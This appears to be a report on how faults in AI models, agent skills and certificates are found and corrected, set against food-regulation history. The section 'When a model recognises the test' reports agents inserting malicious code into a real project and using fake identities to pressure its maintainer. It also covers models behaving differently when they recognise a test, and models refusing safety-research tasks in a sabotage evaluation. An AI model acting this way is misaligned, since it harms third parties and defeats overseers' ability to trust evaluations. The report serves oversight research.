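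False alarms are a problem because malicious models are rare, about one in 2,560 of the Hugging Face uploads. If ModelScan wrongly flagged 4.9% of the harmless ones, it would raise about 5,100 false alarms while catching 12 of the 41 malicious models, or more than 400 false alarms for every real detection. The true ratio may be lower, since the 4.9% comes from pickle files and some uploads use safer formats. Hugging Face's own labels have the same problem. Among the popular pickle files that Qin and colleagues checked, the site had labelled 21 "unsafe", and all 21 were harmless.

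A better scanner may reduce both kinds of error. Qin and colleagues built one that traces what a file's instructions would do and uses a language model to judge whether that looks like normal loading. It caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. With a smaller language model, it missed 24 of the malicious files. Anyone reporting a "safe" result from such a scanner would therefore need to name the language model it used.

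### How quickly malicious models disappear

Hugging Face tends to act fast when someone reports a malicious model. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two that the site's scans had not flagged, as heise online's *Hugging Face* reports. The site removed both within 24 hours of disclosure, according to CNCF's *nullifAI*. Detection can take longer. One of the models Ali and Case found was online for three days and was downloaded 108 times before anyone detected it.

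In May 2026 someone copied the description of a genuine OpenAI model into a new repository and added a program that stole passwords. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, describes how the repository became the top trending item on Hugging Face, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated that number, so it is a poor guide to how many people ran the program. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it on 7 May. HiddenLayer also found nearly the same program in six repositories from 24 April, 13 days older than the one that drew attention. That repository's popularity, even if faked, may have led to its being detected sooner.

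### Marketplaces for agent add-ons

An agent skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an AI agent follows to carry out a task. Agents often have access to files, passwords and a command line, so a malicious skill can do damage even if it contains no code. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that ClawHub, the public marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw, grew from about 33,000 to 65,000 skills between March and June 2026.

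At the start of that year, anyone with a week-old account could publish a skill on ClawHub. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that Koi Security began auditing ClawHub in late January and disclosed a coordinated campaign of password-stealing skills on 1 February. *ASTELD* (2026) reports that Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or about 12%, and that a larger scan by another company found at least 824 among some 10,700, or about 8%. By 5 February investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The percentages therefore partly reflect how many copies a few attackers uploaded.

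Marketplaces now scan skills automatically, but their scanners rarely flag the same skills. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, collected 238,180 skills from three marketplaces and the code-hosting site GitHub. The share of skills that failed a scan ranged from 3.79% to 41.93%, depending on the scanner and the marketplace. Five scanners had checked the same 27,111 skills, and only 33 of these failed all five scans.

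Holzbauer and colleagues then used a language model to compare the skill in each of 2,887 flagged cases with the software project around it. A skill that runs system commands looks less suspicious if it belongs to a documented tool for managing servers. Only 15 cases, or 0.52%, still seemed suspicious. Two researchers reviewed 18 of the flagged projects by hand and considered all of them harmless. Most of the alarms were probably false, but the comparison left out ClawHub, where the known campaign took place. An attacker could also build a convincing project around a malicious skill.

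Xiong and Zhang tested ClawHub's scanners against human judgement. Two reviewers examined 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, discussed their disagreements and decided that 69 needed attention. After weighting for how they had drawn the sample, Xiong and Zhang estimated that a scanner based on a language model caught 61% of such skills, the malware service VirusTotal 25% and a scanner that searches for fixed patterns 22%. The reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged.

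A skill that needs attention is not necessarily malicious, and the estimates cover only 276 skills whose exact files were available. Still, the estimates suggest that a clean result on ClawHub is weak evidence of safety. Other users add little scrutiny, since 78% of the skills had neither a star nor a comment.

Most malicious skills eventually disappear. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) reports 627 confirmed malicious skills among the 66,157 on ClawHub on 20 April 2026. By 15 July, 86 days later, only 23 were still identifiable. Ordinary turnover cannot explain this, because about 2.5% of all listings vanished in 22 days in Xiong and Zhang's data, which would remove only about 9% in 86 days at the same pace. The two snapshots do not show when each skill disappeared or who removed it, so 86 days is an upper limit on how long most of them lasted after the first. Removal was also incomplete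 earlier in the year, when *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) documented 76 malicious skills but withheld some details, partly because several were still active.

A scan result can also become outdated when the marketplace only links to a skill hosted elsewhere. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listed skills in seven abandoned repositories that a stranger could have taken over and filled with different content. They reserved the account names to prevent this and warned the marketplaces. ClawHub is less exposed because it distributes its own copies.

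### Certificates for companies and agents

A scan examines a component, but many certificates cover the company that makes it. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system. The organisation pays an accredited certifier to assess that system. The certifier first reviews the system's documents and design, then checks whether it works in practice, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. The certificate lasts three years, with yearly audits.

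The auditor looks at how the company assesses and controls risk, and does not have to test each model. A company could release an unsafe model and keep its certificate if it had followed adequate procedures. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, the certifier suspends a certificate if the company's management system persistently or seriously fails the requirements, or if the company refuses the regular audits. If the company does not fix the problem in time, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows what it covers.

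The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, runs a programme called STAR for AI. At its self-assessment level, a company certifies itself by answering a questionnaire about its own controls and publishing the answers in the Alliance's public register. The company bears the cost of preparing the answers. No outside auditor tests them or issues a certificate that could be withdrawn, so correcting a wrong answer depends mainly on the company.

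AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, comes closer to testing behaviour. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a venture-backed start-up, launched it in 2025. According to the security specialist Zeltser, it has more than 50 controls, with yearly audits and quarterly technical retests. The auditing firm Sensiba says that auditors must review an agent's production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent must be tested with thousands of hostile prompts before it can be certified.

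The applicant pays here too. According to the auditor Schellman, the start-up that owns the standard helps the applicant fix any gaps and then runs the technical tests, before a separate auditor decides whether the agent conforms. Schellman stresses that it acts only as an assessor, but it relies partly on tests by a company that has helped the client prepare and that benefits when more agents pass. If the start-up also insures the agents, as its name suggests, it would have a reason to be strict, because a lax test could cost it money.

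Frequent retests can limit how long a fault goes undetected. If faults begin at random times and the next retest always catches them, they go undetected for an average of about six and a half weeks with quarterly tests and about 26 weeks with yearly tests. Real tests will miss some faults, and developers may update an agent several times between tests.

There seems to be no well-known case of a certifier withdrawing an ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1 certificate over an AI failure. Both schemes are young, so this could mean that few certified companies have had an AI failure, that certifiers rarely act, or that they withdraw certificates without publicity. Without such a case, nobody can yet measure how long a withdrawal takes.

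### Delve and LiteLLM

Delve is a start-up that sells software for obtaining security certificates quickly. Its services cover ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security, and SOC 2, an auditor's report on how a company protects its customers' data. Delve had raised $32 million at a $300 million valuation, according to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*.

In March 2026, *Delve*, by an anonymous author using the name DeepDelver (2026), accused the company Delve of producing fake evidence, writing auditors' conclusions for them and sending clients to firms that approved reports without proper checks. TechCrunch's *Delve whistleblower strikes again, with alleged receipts about 'fake compliance'* reports that the author later presented a video and Slack messages as further evidence.

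Delve denies the accusations. It attributes the similarities between its clients' reports to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Infinity Compliance reports that Delve's chief executive called the claims "falsified" and "AI-generated". Templates could explain similar wording, but not invented evidence, if there was any. Captain Compliance reports that Delve has since left Y Combinator, the start-up programme that backed it, but this does not prove the accusations.

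Inc. lists the AI company Lovable among the Delve clients that announced a move to rivals, while Infinity Compliance reports that Lovable said it is not a Delve customer. Both could be true if Lovable had left Delve before saying so.

LiteLLM makes an open-source library that lets programs use many companies' AI models through a single interface. TechCrunch describes LiteLLM as a high-profile Delve customer and reports that it had used Delve for security certifications before malware infected its open-source project. The infection is better established than the accusations against Delve, but the order of events does not show that Delve's work contributed to the infection.

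A genuine certificate would not have covered the failure directly, because SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 concern a company's controls, not whether a particular release of a library is free of malware. An auditor might have examined related controls, such as who could publish a new version, if they were in scope. A careful audit could have made an infection less likely but could not have ruled one out.

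If the accusations are true, Delve's customers may also have unknowingly misled their own clients. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that the liability may fall on the companies that relied on the certificates. The supplier of a false certificate would then bear only part of the loss and have less reason to check its work.

### How users learn that a component's status has changed

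In this table, removal from a site counts as reclassification. The dates for Delve depend on an accusation that it disputes.

| Case | Start of fault | First credible evidence | Acknowledgement | Formal reclassification | Effect in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Hugging Face models | Unknown | February 2025 | Within 24 hours of disclosure | Within 24 hours of disclosure | Unknown for downloaded copies |
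| Model found by Ali and Case | Spring 2026 | Three days after upload | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown for downloaded copies |
| Fake OpenAI repository | Early May 2026 | 7 May 2026 | By 8 May 2026 | By 8 May 2026 | Unknown for downloaded copies |
| 604 ClawHub skills | By 20 April 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | By 15 July 2026 | Unknown for installed copies |
| Delve's certificates (alleged) | Unknown | By 19 March 2026, disputed | None; Delve denies the claims | None known | None known |

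A site can remove a malicious component in a day, but the people who already have it need to be warned. A security advisory is a public notice that lists the affected versions and the steps users should take. HiddenLayer, for example, listed all the repositories it had found and told anyone who had run the program on Windows to treat the computer as fully compromised. Deleting the file would not have been enough, because the program could already have sent the passwords to the attackers. For malware, the uptake lag understates the harm, because running it once can do most of the damage.

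Without an advisory, users may not be able to tell why a component is gone. Hugging Face shows a repository as safe again once the owner removes the suspicious file, which is accurate for new users but doesn't warn earlier ones. While Xiong and Zhang were studying ClawHub, its public archive of skill files became inaccessible and the marketplace stopped showing users' comments. Someone who had installed a skill that later disappeared would have had fewer ways to find out what it did.

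A version pin is an instruction to install one exact version of a component. It protects a project from a malicious update, but it also keeps a faulty version in place until someone changes the pin. Digregorio and colleagues looked at downloads of Keras after version 3.9 fixed a serious flaw and found that releases from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer releases. They do not treat this as rigorous proof of slow adoption, and automated systems may account for many of the downloads. Pins also offer little protection for a connector that runs on its supplier's server, since the supplier decides which version runs.

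A component inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists every part of a product, with its version. A company can automatically compare this list with new advisories. For a model, the inventory should record the exact revision of the file as well as its name, because the owner can replace the file under the same name. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* describes a commercial service that scans public models every few hours and updates a database of malicious ones. It also warns that the service's findings can differ from Hugging Face's, so a company that uses both needs a rule for when they conflict.

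AI models can keep recommending a software package even after its well-publicised removal. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested which packages they suggest to programmers. At least 23 of the suggested names had belonged to packages with malware that the registries npm and PyPI had since removed. npm had replaced 13 of them with harmless placeholders under the same names, so a programmer who followed the suggestion would not get the original malware. The ten on PyPI were gone, though public records still marked them as malicious.

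## Surveys and experiments on the reliability of self-assessment

When a developer assesses its own model, outsiders know only what the developer publishes, whereas a customer who receives a certificate can at least ask who issued it and against which standard. Several research groups now survey what developers publish. A few experiments show how assessments go wrong, either because the assessor has a reason to skew the result or because an honest assessor relies on a weak test.

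### What developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored model developers on whether they disclose facts such as the results of their risk tests. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) collected public information about AI agents. Outside experts graded companies on their safety practices for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

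| | Transparency Index | Agent Index | Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 13 developers | 30 agents | 9 developers |
| Method | 100 yes-or-no indicators; two people score each one separately | 45 pieces of information per agent; a second person reviews each entry | 37 indicators in six areas; seven experts give grades from A+ to F |
| Company involvement | 7 wrote their own reports; all 13 could respond to their scores | 23% replied; 4 of 30 gave substantive comments | 5 of 9 answered a questionnaire |
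| Overall result | Average of 40.69 out of 100, from 14 (xAI and Midjourney) to 95 (IBM) | No public information for 135 of 240 safety entries | Best grade C+ (Anthropic); xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed |

Developers publish much more about what their models can do than about what could go wrong. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of 13 developers published results from ability tests, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only IBM published enough code and prompts for outsiders to repeat its risk tests. Wan and colleagues suggest that developers publish more about ability because good scores attract customers, while risk results could help someone sue. None of the 13 disclosed how much their training data overlapped with their ability tests, so a reader can't tell whether the answers were in a model's training data.

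Agents are worse documented. Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30, and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four had safety documentation for the agent itself rather than for the model inside it. Agents that businesses configure for their own work had the largest gaps, with 66% of their safety entries empty, compared with 44% for chat products. HubSpot, for example, disclosed that an outside company had tried to break into its Breeze agents, but not how or with what result.

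The Transparency Index average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, but this is weak evidence that developers became more secretive. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and Wan and colleagues made several of the others stricter. Companies that write their own reports also tend to score higher, and their number fell from 14 to seven. Some disclosures did disappear, such as the computing power and energy AI21 Labs used for training, which it published in 2024 but not in 2025.

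### What the companies object to

Seven companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, declined to take part in the Transparency Index. One told Wan and colleagues that it was not an AI developer, and another that its team was too busy. A third considered this kind of transparency inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses. This last objection is hard to accept, because the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all focus on business customers.

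The companies that Wan and colleagues scored often disputed or added to the first results, and their scores rose by 9.71 points on average. Some of that increase came from correcting mistakes and some from new disclosures, so the final score partly reflects how much effort a company put into answering.

A company may run tests without publishing them, so Staufer and colleagues recorded "none found" when they found no information and "none" only when they could confirm that something did not exist. They also gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but few did.

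The Safety Index is more open to dispute because its experts choose how much weight to give each indicator. Companies can earn credit for answering the institute's questionnaire and for endorsing a 2025 statement against developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could reasonably refuse to endorse the statement and still test its models well. The experts also marked down Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with this result. Those promises concern how a company would respond to a danger, so weakening them does not make its existing risk ratings less accurate.

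### A claim can be checkable and false

Disclosure scores measure whether outsiders can check a claim, and a checkable claim may still be wrong. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume official reports are truthful. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) likewise warns that the index's grades do not certify how safely individual models perform in use.

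The institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026, and its experts gave Anthropic the highest grade for its safety framework. They could not have known that Anthropic was wrong about who used its models without its bioweapon filters, because the company did not publish the correction until August. A company that publishes nothing, however, scores badly even if all its private conclusions are correct.

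Disclosure still makes errors easier to find, since anyone with the necessary skill can rerun IBM's risk tests.

### The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI

An outsider can also check whether a promised assessment exists. In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. For each danger, it would place the model in one of three risk tiers, which would determine the safeguards.

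Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI in September 2026 of breaking the law at least three times. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The published documentation for these models does not mention the tiers and has no section on any of the four dangers.

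OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It said that its older Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach, and that the new document explained how its practices fit particular regulations. It had assessed the models under the older framework and given Astra the highest rating, "critical", for cybersecurity.

The reply is reasonable for cyberattacks, where readers can find an assessment under another name. It is much weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not cover. OpenAI may have assessed that danger privately, in which case its models could be as safe as it believes, but outsiders could not check. The complaint is therefore about a missing determination and is not evidence that any of the models is dangerous.

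If the complaint is right, the undetected period was zero, because anyone could have found the fault on the first day by comparing two long documents, the June documentation and the May promise. OpenAI had still not acknowledged a fault by 14 September, when Forlini reported the accusation. By then the recognition lag had reached 76 to 105 days, depending on the day of the June release.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

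The strongest experimental evidence on paid assessors comes from pollution control. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The regulator could strike off dishonest auditors, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and a proper one cost around 40,000 for a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

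Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system in a two-year trial with the regulator. The trial covered 473 factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them in the new system and left 240 under the old rules. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
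- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically within about ten days.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took readings at a sample of factories still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. They found that 29% of the old-style audits had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible. Under the new system, the share of false reports was 23 percentage points lower, about 6%.

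Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully for the factories in the new one, so the improvement did not simply come from attracting more honest auditors. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower among factories in the new system than among those in the old one, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest factories.

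### What carries over to AI certifiers

The trial suggests that the threat of losing a licence is not enough to keep assessors honest when their clients choose and pay them. Many AI certifiers work under similar terms. The trial also shows that the same assessor can become much more truthful under different terms, so even a certifier with a good reputation needs a good payment system.

Duflo and colleagues tested all four changes together and could not separate their effects, so their experiment does not show that paying certifiers from a common fund would work by itself. They did find some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped. They expect each change to depend on the others. For example, a higher fee without rechecks would leave room for side payments, and rechecks would achieve less if factories could still choose a lenient auditor. A common fund for AI certifiers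 should therefore come with random assignment and repeat tests.

Repeat tests are harder for AI. Two technicians can sample the same outlet with the same procedure and compare the results with a legal limit. Someone can also rerun a fixed set of questions on a fixed version of a model, if the developer keeps that version available. But a conclusion such as "this model would not significantly help a terrorist" depends on judgement, and there is no second reading to compare it with. Rechecks could expose a certifier that invented its results, but would help little when a certifier honestly ran a poor test.

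Gujarat also had many more auditors to choose from, with 42 audit firms working in the first year and 34 in the second. If only three or four organisations can test a frontier model, assigning them at random changes less, and excluding a bad one leaves only two or three. Finally, the factories had a reason to respond to honest reports, because the regulator could fine them, close them or cut off their electricity. An AI developer has less reason to respond if no authority can act on what the certifier finds. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors or countries.

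### Certifying an emotion recogniser

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) describe errors that better incentives would not have prevented. They assessed the software in RIOT, an art installation that films viewers' faces and changes the plot of a film according to their emotions. They used a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, with detailed questions on six dimensions of trustworthiness.

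In an earlier attempt, the researchers relied on the software's documentation and identified several faults, but they could not fix them because nobody was maintaining the original program any more. For the new study, they rebuilt the model and tested it themselves. It chose correctly among four emotions about 54% of the time, clearly better than the 25% expected by chance. The documentation had reported accuracy but omitted the model's confidence, which averaged only about 27%.

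A second measure, entropy, confirmed the problem. Entropy is highest when a model gives every answer the same probability, and for four answers the maximum is ln 4, or about 1.386. The model's entropy was 1.38, so it spread its probability almost evenly over the four emotions even when its first choice was right. The original data also had no labels for gender, race or age, so testing for unfair differences was impossible.

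The researchers built a larger model, added a third collection of faces, gave more weight to rare emotions and labelled the images by gender, race and age. They also trained the model on images altered to imitate poor lighting, headscarves and caps.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable parameters | About 1,700 | More than 300,000 |
| Original images | 20,940 | 23,630 |
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
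| Confidence | About 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Gap between women and men | Not measured | 3.56 percentage points |
| Largest gap between racial groups | Not measured | 7.85 percentage points |

They then certified the new model as reliable and fair. It is probably more accurate than the old one, though the two accuracy figures come from different sets of images. Its higher confidence is less clearly an improvement. If 78.7% is the average confidence over all predictions, the new model is about ten percentage points more confident than its accuracy justifies, whereas the old model was right twice as often as its confidence implied. Overconfidence does little harm in an art installation, but it could mislead someone who used the score to decide which results to trust.

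The fairness result has a large exception for people aged 70 or over. The model was right for only 45.61% of them, compared with more than 68% of people under 70. Autischer and colleagues could not find more training images of older people and did not consider them the installation's main audience. They acknowledge that this problem would have to be solved before the model could be certified for other uses. A company that used the model unchanged in software for care homes therefore could not rely on the original result.

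The assessment covered only reliability and fairness, leaving out autonomy and control, transparency, safety and security, and data protection. The researchers say they lacked the time, although they had rated some of the omitted dimensions as carrying a similar, medium level of risk. The omission of data protection is surprising for a system that films people's faces. The researchers also built, tested and certified the model themselves, so the study doesn't show what an independent assessor would have added. Calling the system "certified" without naming the two dimensions assessed would be misleading.

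### When a model recognises the test

Factories in Gujarat knew when their auditor was coming and could run their filters properly that day. Language models can also sometimes recognise a test, from an artificial task or an unlikely coincidence, and may then behave differently from how they behave in use.

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, led to one of the most direct studies of this problem. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that during routine tests in the summer of 2026, AI agents tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer, a real person, into accepting the code.

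According to Cyber Daily, AISI had misconfigured the tasks so that they had no apparent solution, which pushed the agents towards more extreme methods. AISI had also assumed that models with alignment training did not need explicit instructions to avoid manipulating people. AISI does not sell models, so a tester can evidently be independent of developers and still rely on an untested assumption.

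In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, AISI replayed the scenario with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when the researchers asked it separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful. A safety test consisting of questions about right and wrong would therefore have been falsely reassuring.

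Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also stated more often that they were in a test. Better training may have made them safer, or they may have behaved well because they recognised the situation. Suppose that a model recognises a share *q* of tests, attacks at rate *a* when it does and at rate *b* when it does not. The rate that testers see is:

*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two models each attack in 10% of the tests they recognise as tests (*a*) and 60% of those they don't (*b*). The older model recognises 20% of tests, so it attacks in 50% of them overall. Its successor recognises 80%, so its measured rate is 20%. Both models would still attack 60% of the time in a real situation that they did not mistake for a test. A developer that looked only at the measured rates would conclude that its new model was much safer.

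A test can also exaggerate the danger. A model that treats everything as a simulation may attack more freely in a test than it would in use, making *a* higher than *b*. In the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, its models discounted evidence that their targets were real. In the replay, telling Mythos 5 that the target was real had no visible effect, which suggests that the difference between *a* and *b* may be small for that model. But it might not have believed the researchers.

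Counting how often a model mentions being tested does not show whether recognising a test changes its behaviour, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down, or mention the possibility and act as it would have anyway. Testers learn more by randomly varying the clues that suggest a test and comparing the results, as AISI did with its statement about the real target. They can also compare test results with logs of ordinary use, if the developer has kept the logs and gives them access.

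A model can pass a sabotage test by refusing the task, even if it does not recognise that it is being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as programming assistants in an AI laboratory. They confirmed no case of sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to take part in the research. When a model refuses, testers cannot see whether it would have done the work honestly. AISI had warned in 2025 that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when it was confident of success. If a test never offers such an opportunity, running it more often will not reveal this kind of sabotage.

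These results weaken any determination that relies mainly on good behaviour in tests, including METR's and Anthropic's judgements about misalignment to the extent that they do. They matter less for a claim that a model lacks an ability, although a model that recognised the test could also hide what it can do. Users can also change how an open-weight model behaves after it has been tested. In another study published in October 2026, AISI found that filtering dangerous material out of the training data was an effective safeguard for models that work with proteins, but that fine-tuning might undo it. A developer could therefore publish an accurate test result for such a model and still be wrong about the versions people later use.

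## The record of older regimes for food, vehicles, drugs and privacy seals

Most of the AI cases began after 2015, so they cannot include a fault that took 20 years to surface. US food companies have certified their own ingredients since 1958, and US carmakers their own vehicles since the late 1960s, which is long enough to show how slow revision can be.

### Generally recognised as safe

The Food Additives Amendment of 1958 requires a company to get FDA approval before it adds a new substance to food. The law exempts any substance that qualified experts generally recognise as safe, or GRAS, for its intended use. According to *From Voluntary to Mandatory* (Reynolds, Brossi and colleagues, 2026), people originally understood this to mean common ingredients such as vinegar and flour. But the exemption also covers new substances, and a company may decide for itself that a substance qualifies.

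On paper, the standard is demanding. Competent scientists must be reasonably certain that the substance is harmless in its intended use, and the evidence must be as good as an application for approval would need. The essential data must also be public, because experts cannot generally recognise a substance as safe from evidence they have not seen. A company may instead rely on a substance's history of common use in food before 1958. A genuine dispute among experts defeats the claim, though they need not be unanimous. If AI law copied this standard, developers could not certify a model on the basis of private test results.

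A company can reach its conclusion, keep the file and start selling without telling anyone. The impact analysis in FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* assumes that between 1,000 and 3,000 substances are in use based on findings the agency has never received. The lower figure comes from a 2011 study that relied partly on interviews with the food industry, and the upper figure is an assumption. The agency admits that it may learn of an unsafe substance only after a public health concern emerges.

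Defenders of the system argue that it follows the wording of the law and that the government could not handle a large volume of notices, according to JD Supra's *FDA's Focus on Self-Affirmed GRAS*. Critics reply that it rewards questionable interpretations of the evidence.

### What the FDA's letters mean

Since 1998 companies have been able to send the FDA a voluntary notice of their conclusion. By March 2025 the agency had resolved 1,215 of these notices, and another 94 were pending.

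| FDA's answer | Meaning | Notices |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | The agency has no questions at present about the company's conclusion | 961 |
| Cease to evaluate | The agency has stopped its evaluation at the company's request | 231 |
| Insufficient basis | The notice does not support the company's conclusion | 23 |

A "no questions" letter is not an approval, and the company remains responsible for its conclusion that the substance is safe. The FDA formally rejected 1.9% of resolved notices, but a company that expects a rejection can ask the agency to stop evaluating its notice. Under the current rules, this has no legal consequences, and the company may keep selling the substance. If all 231 notices stopped this way would have failed, the true failure rate would be 21%. Some companies probably had other reasons for stopping, so the true rate is probably between 1.9% and 21%. A public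 register of AI certificates would also understate failures if it listed failed applications but not withdrawn ones.

### Partially hydrogenated oils

Manufacturers treat oils with hydrogen to make them firmer and longer-lasting, but partial hydrogenation also creates trans fat. The food industry has used partially hydrogenated oils widely since the 1940s in products such as margarine and baked goods. The most common ones, made from soybean and cottonseed oil, never appeared on the FDA's lists, according to its *Tentative Determination Regarding Partially Hydrogenated Oils* (2013). The industry considered them generally recognized as safe (GRAS) because people had eaten them before 1958.

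The FDA itself affirmed only two hydrogenated oils as generally recognized as safe (GRAS): a type of rapeseed oil in 1985 and oil from menhaden, a fish, in 1989. Neither was widely used by 2013. The FDA accepted the menhaden oil because it was comparable to the hydrogenated corn and soybean oils already in common use. Its listing therefore depended partly on the industry's own conclusion that those oils were safe.

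Fred Kummerow of the University of Illinois first reported a link between trans fat and heart disease in 1957, according to Illinois News Bureau's *100-year-old trans fat pioneer celebrates news of an FDA ban*. Further warnings followed in the 1970s and 1980s, but two reviews that the FDA commissioned, in 1976 and 1985, were more reassuring, according to Center for Science in the Public Interest's *Artificial Trans Fat*. The Nutrition Source's *Shining the Spotlight on Trans Fats* (2014) describes stronger evidence from 1990 and 1993. In 1990 two Dutch researchers put people on controlled diets and found that trans fat raised LDL cholesterol, which increases the risk of heart disease, and lowered the protective HDL cholesterol. In 1993 a Harvard study estimated that people who got 2% of their energy from healthy unsaturated fat instead of trans fat would cut their risk of heart disease by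 about a third.

The 1990 experiment is the best candidate for the first credible evidence because it tested cause and effect and other scientists could repeat it. A critic of the industry might choose 1957 instead, and a manufacturer might choose 1993.

On 17 November 1999 the FDA concluded that trans fat had harmful effects on cholesterol and proposed that food labels state the amount. The labelling rule took effect in January 2006, though manufacturers could still declare zero for a product with less than half a gram per serving. Denmark had limited industrial trans fat by law in 2003. On 18 May 2004 the Center for Science in the Public Interest (2004), a consumer group, petitioned the FDA to revoke the GRAS status of partially hydrogenated oils. Kummerow filed a second petition in 2009, got no answer and sued in 2013. Three months later the agency announced its tentative decision that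 the oils were not GRAS.

FDA's *Final Determination Regarding Partially Hydrogenated Oils* (2015) followed on 17 June 2015 and gave companies three years to comply. The last compliance date was 1 January 2021, according to Food Safety Magazine (2023). The recognition lag was about nine years from the 1990 experiment, the decision lag was 15 years and seven months, and the uptake lag was three to five and a half years.

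Much of the fall in consumption of trans fat from these oils came before the formal decision, as companies changed their recipes. The FDA estimated that adults ate an average of 4.6 grams a day in 2003. By 2012 its estimate for everyone aged two or over was 1.0 gram. The age groups differ, but the decline was clearly steep. The agency cited an estimate that removing the remaining oils could prevent 3,000 to 7,000 deaths a year. At that rate, 14,000 to 32,000 preventable deaths would have occurred in the four years and seven months between the tentative decision and the 2018 deadline. The real number was probably lower because companies continued to remove the oils during that time.

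It is hard to say when the fault began because GRAS status depends on what experts believe. The oils were as harmful in 1960 as in 1990, but experts may have generally recognised them as safe in 1960. A company could therefore make a legally correct determination that a dangerous ingredient was GRAS.

The FDA's own GRAS listings lasted longest. Food Engineering's *FDA Completes Final Administrative Actions on Partially Hydrogenated Oils in Foods* describes the rule that removed the hydrogenated menhaden and rapeseed oils from the GRAS regulations. The FDA issued it in August 2023, eight years after deciding that no partially hydrogenated oil was GRAS.

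### Brominated vegetable oil

Brominated vegetable oil, first used in the 1920s, keeps the flavouring in citrus drinks from separating. The FDA itself listed it as GRAS, so the original error was the agency's rather than a company's. FDA's *Revocation of Authorization for Use of Brominated Vegetable Oil in Food* (2024) recounts what followed.

In January 1970 the FDA took brominated vegetable oil off the GRAS list because of concerns about toxicity at the level then in use, about 150 parts per million. Later that year it authorised 15 parts per million as an interim measure while longer studies took place. The permission was to last three years, but in 1974 the FDA extended it indefinitely, and it remained in force until 2024.

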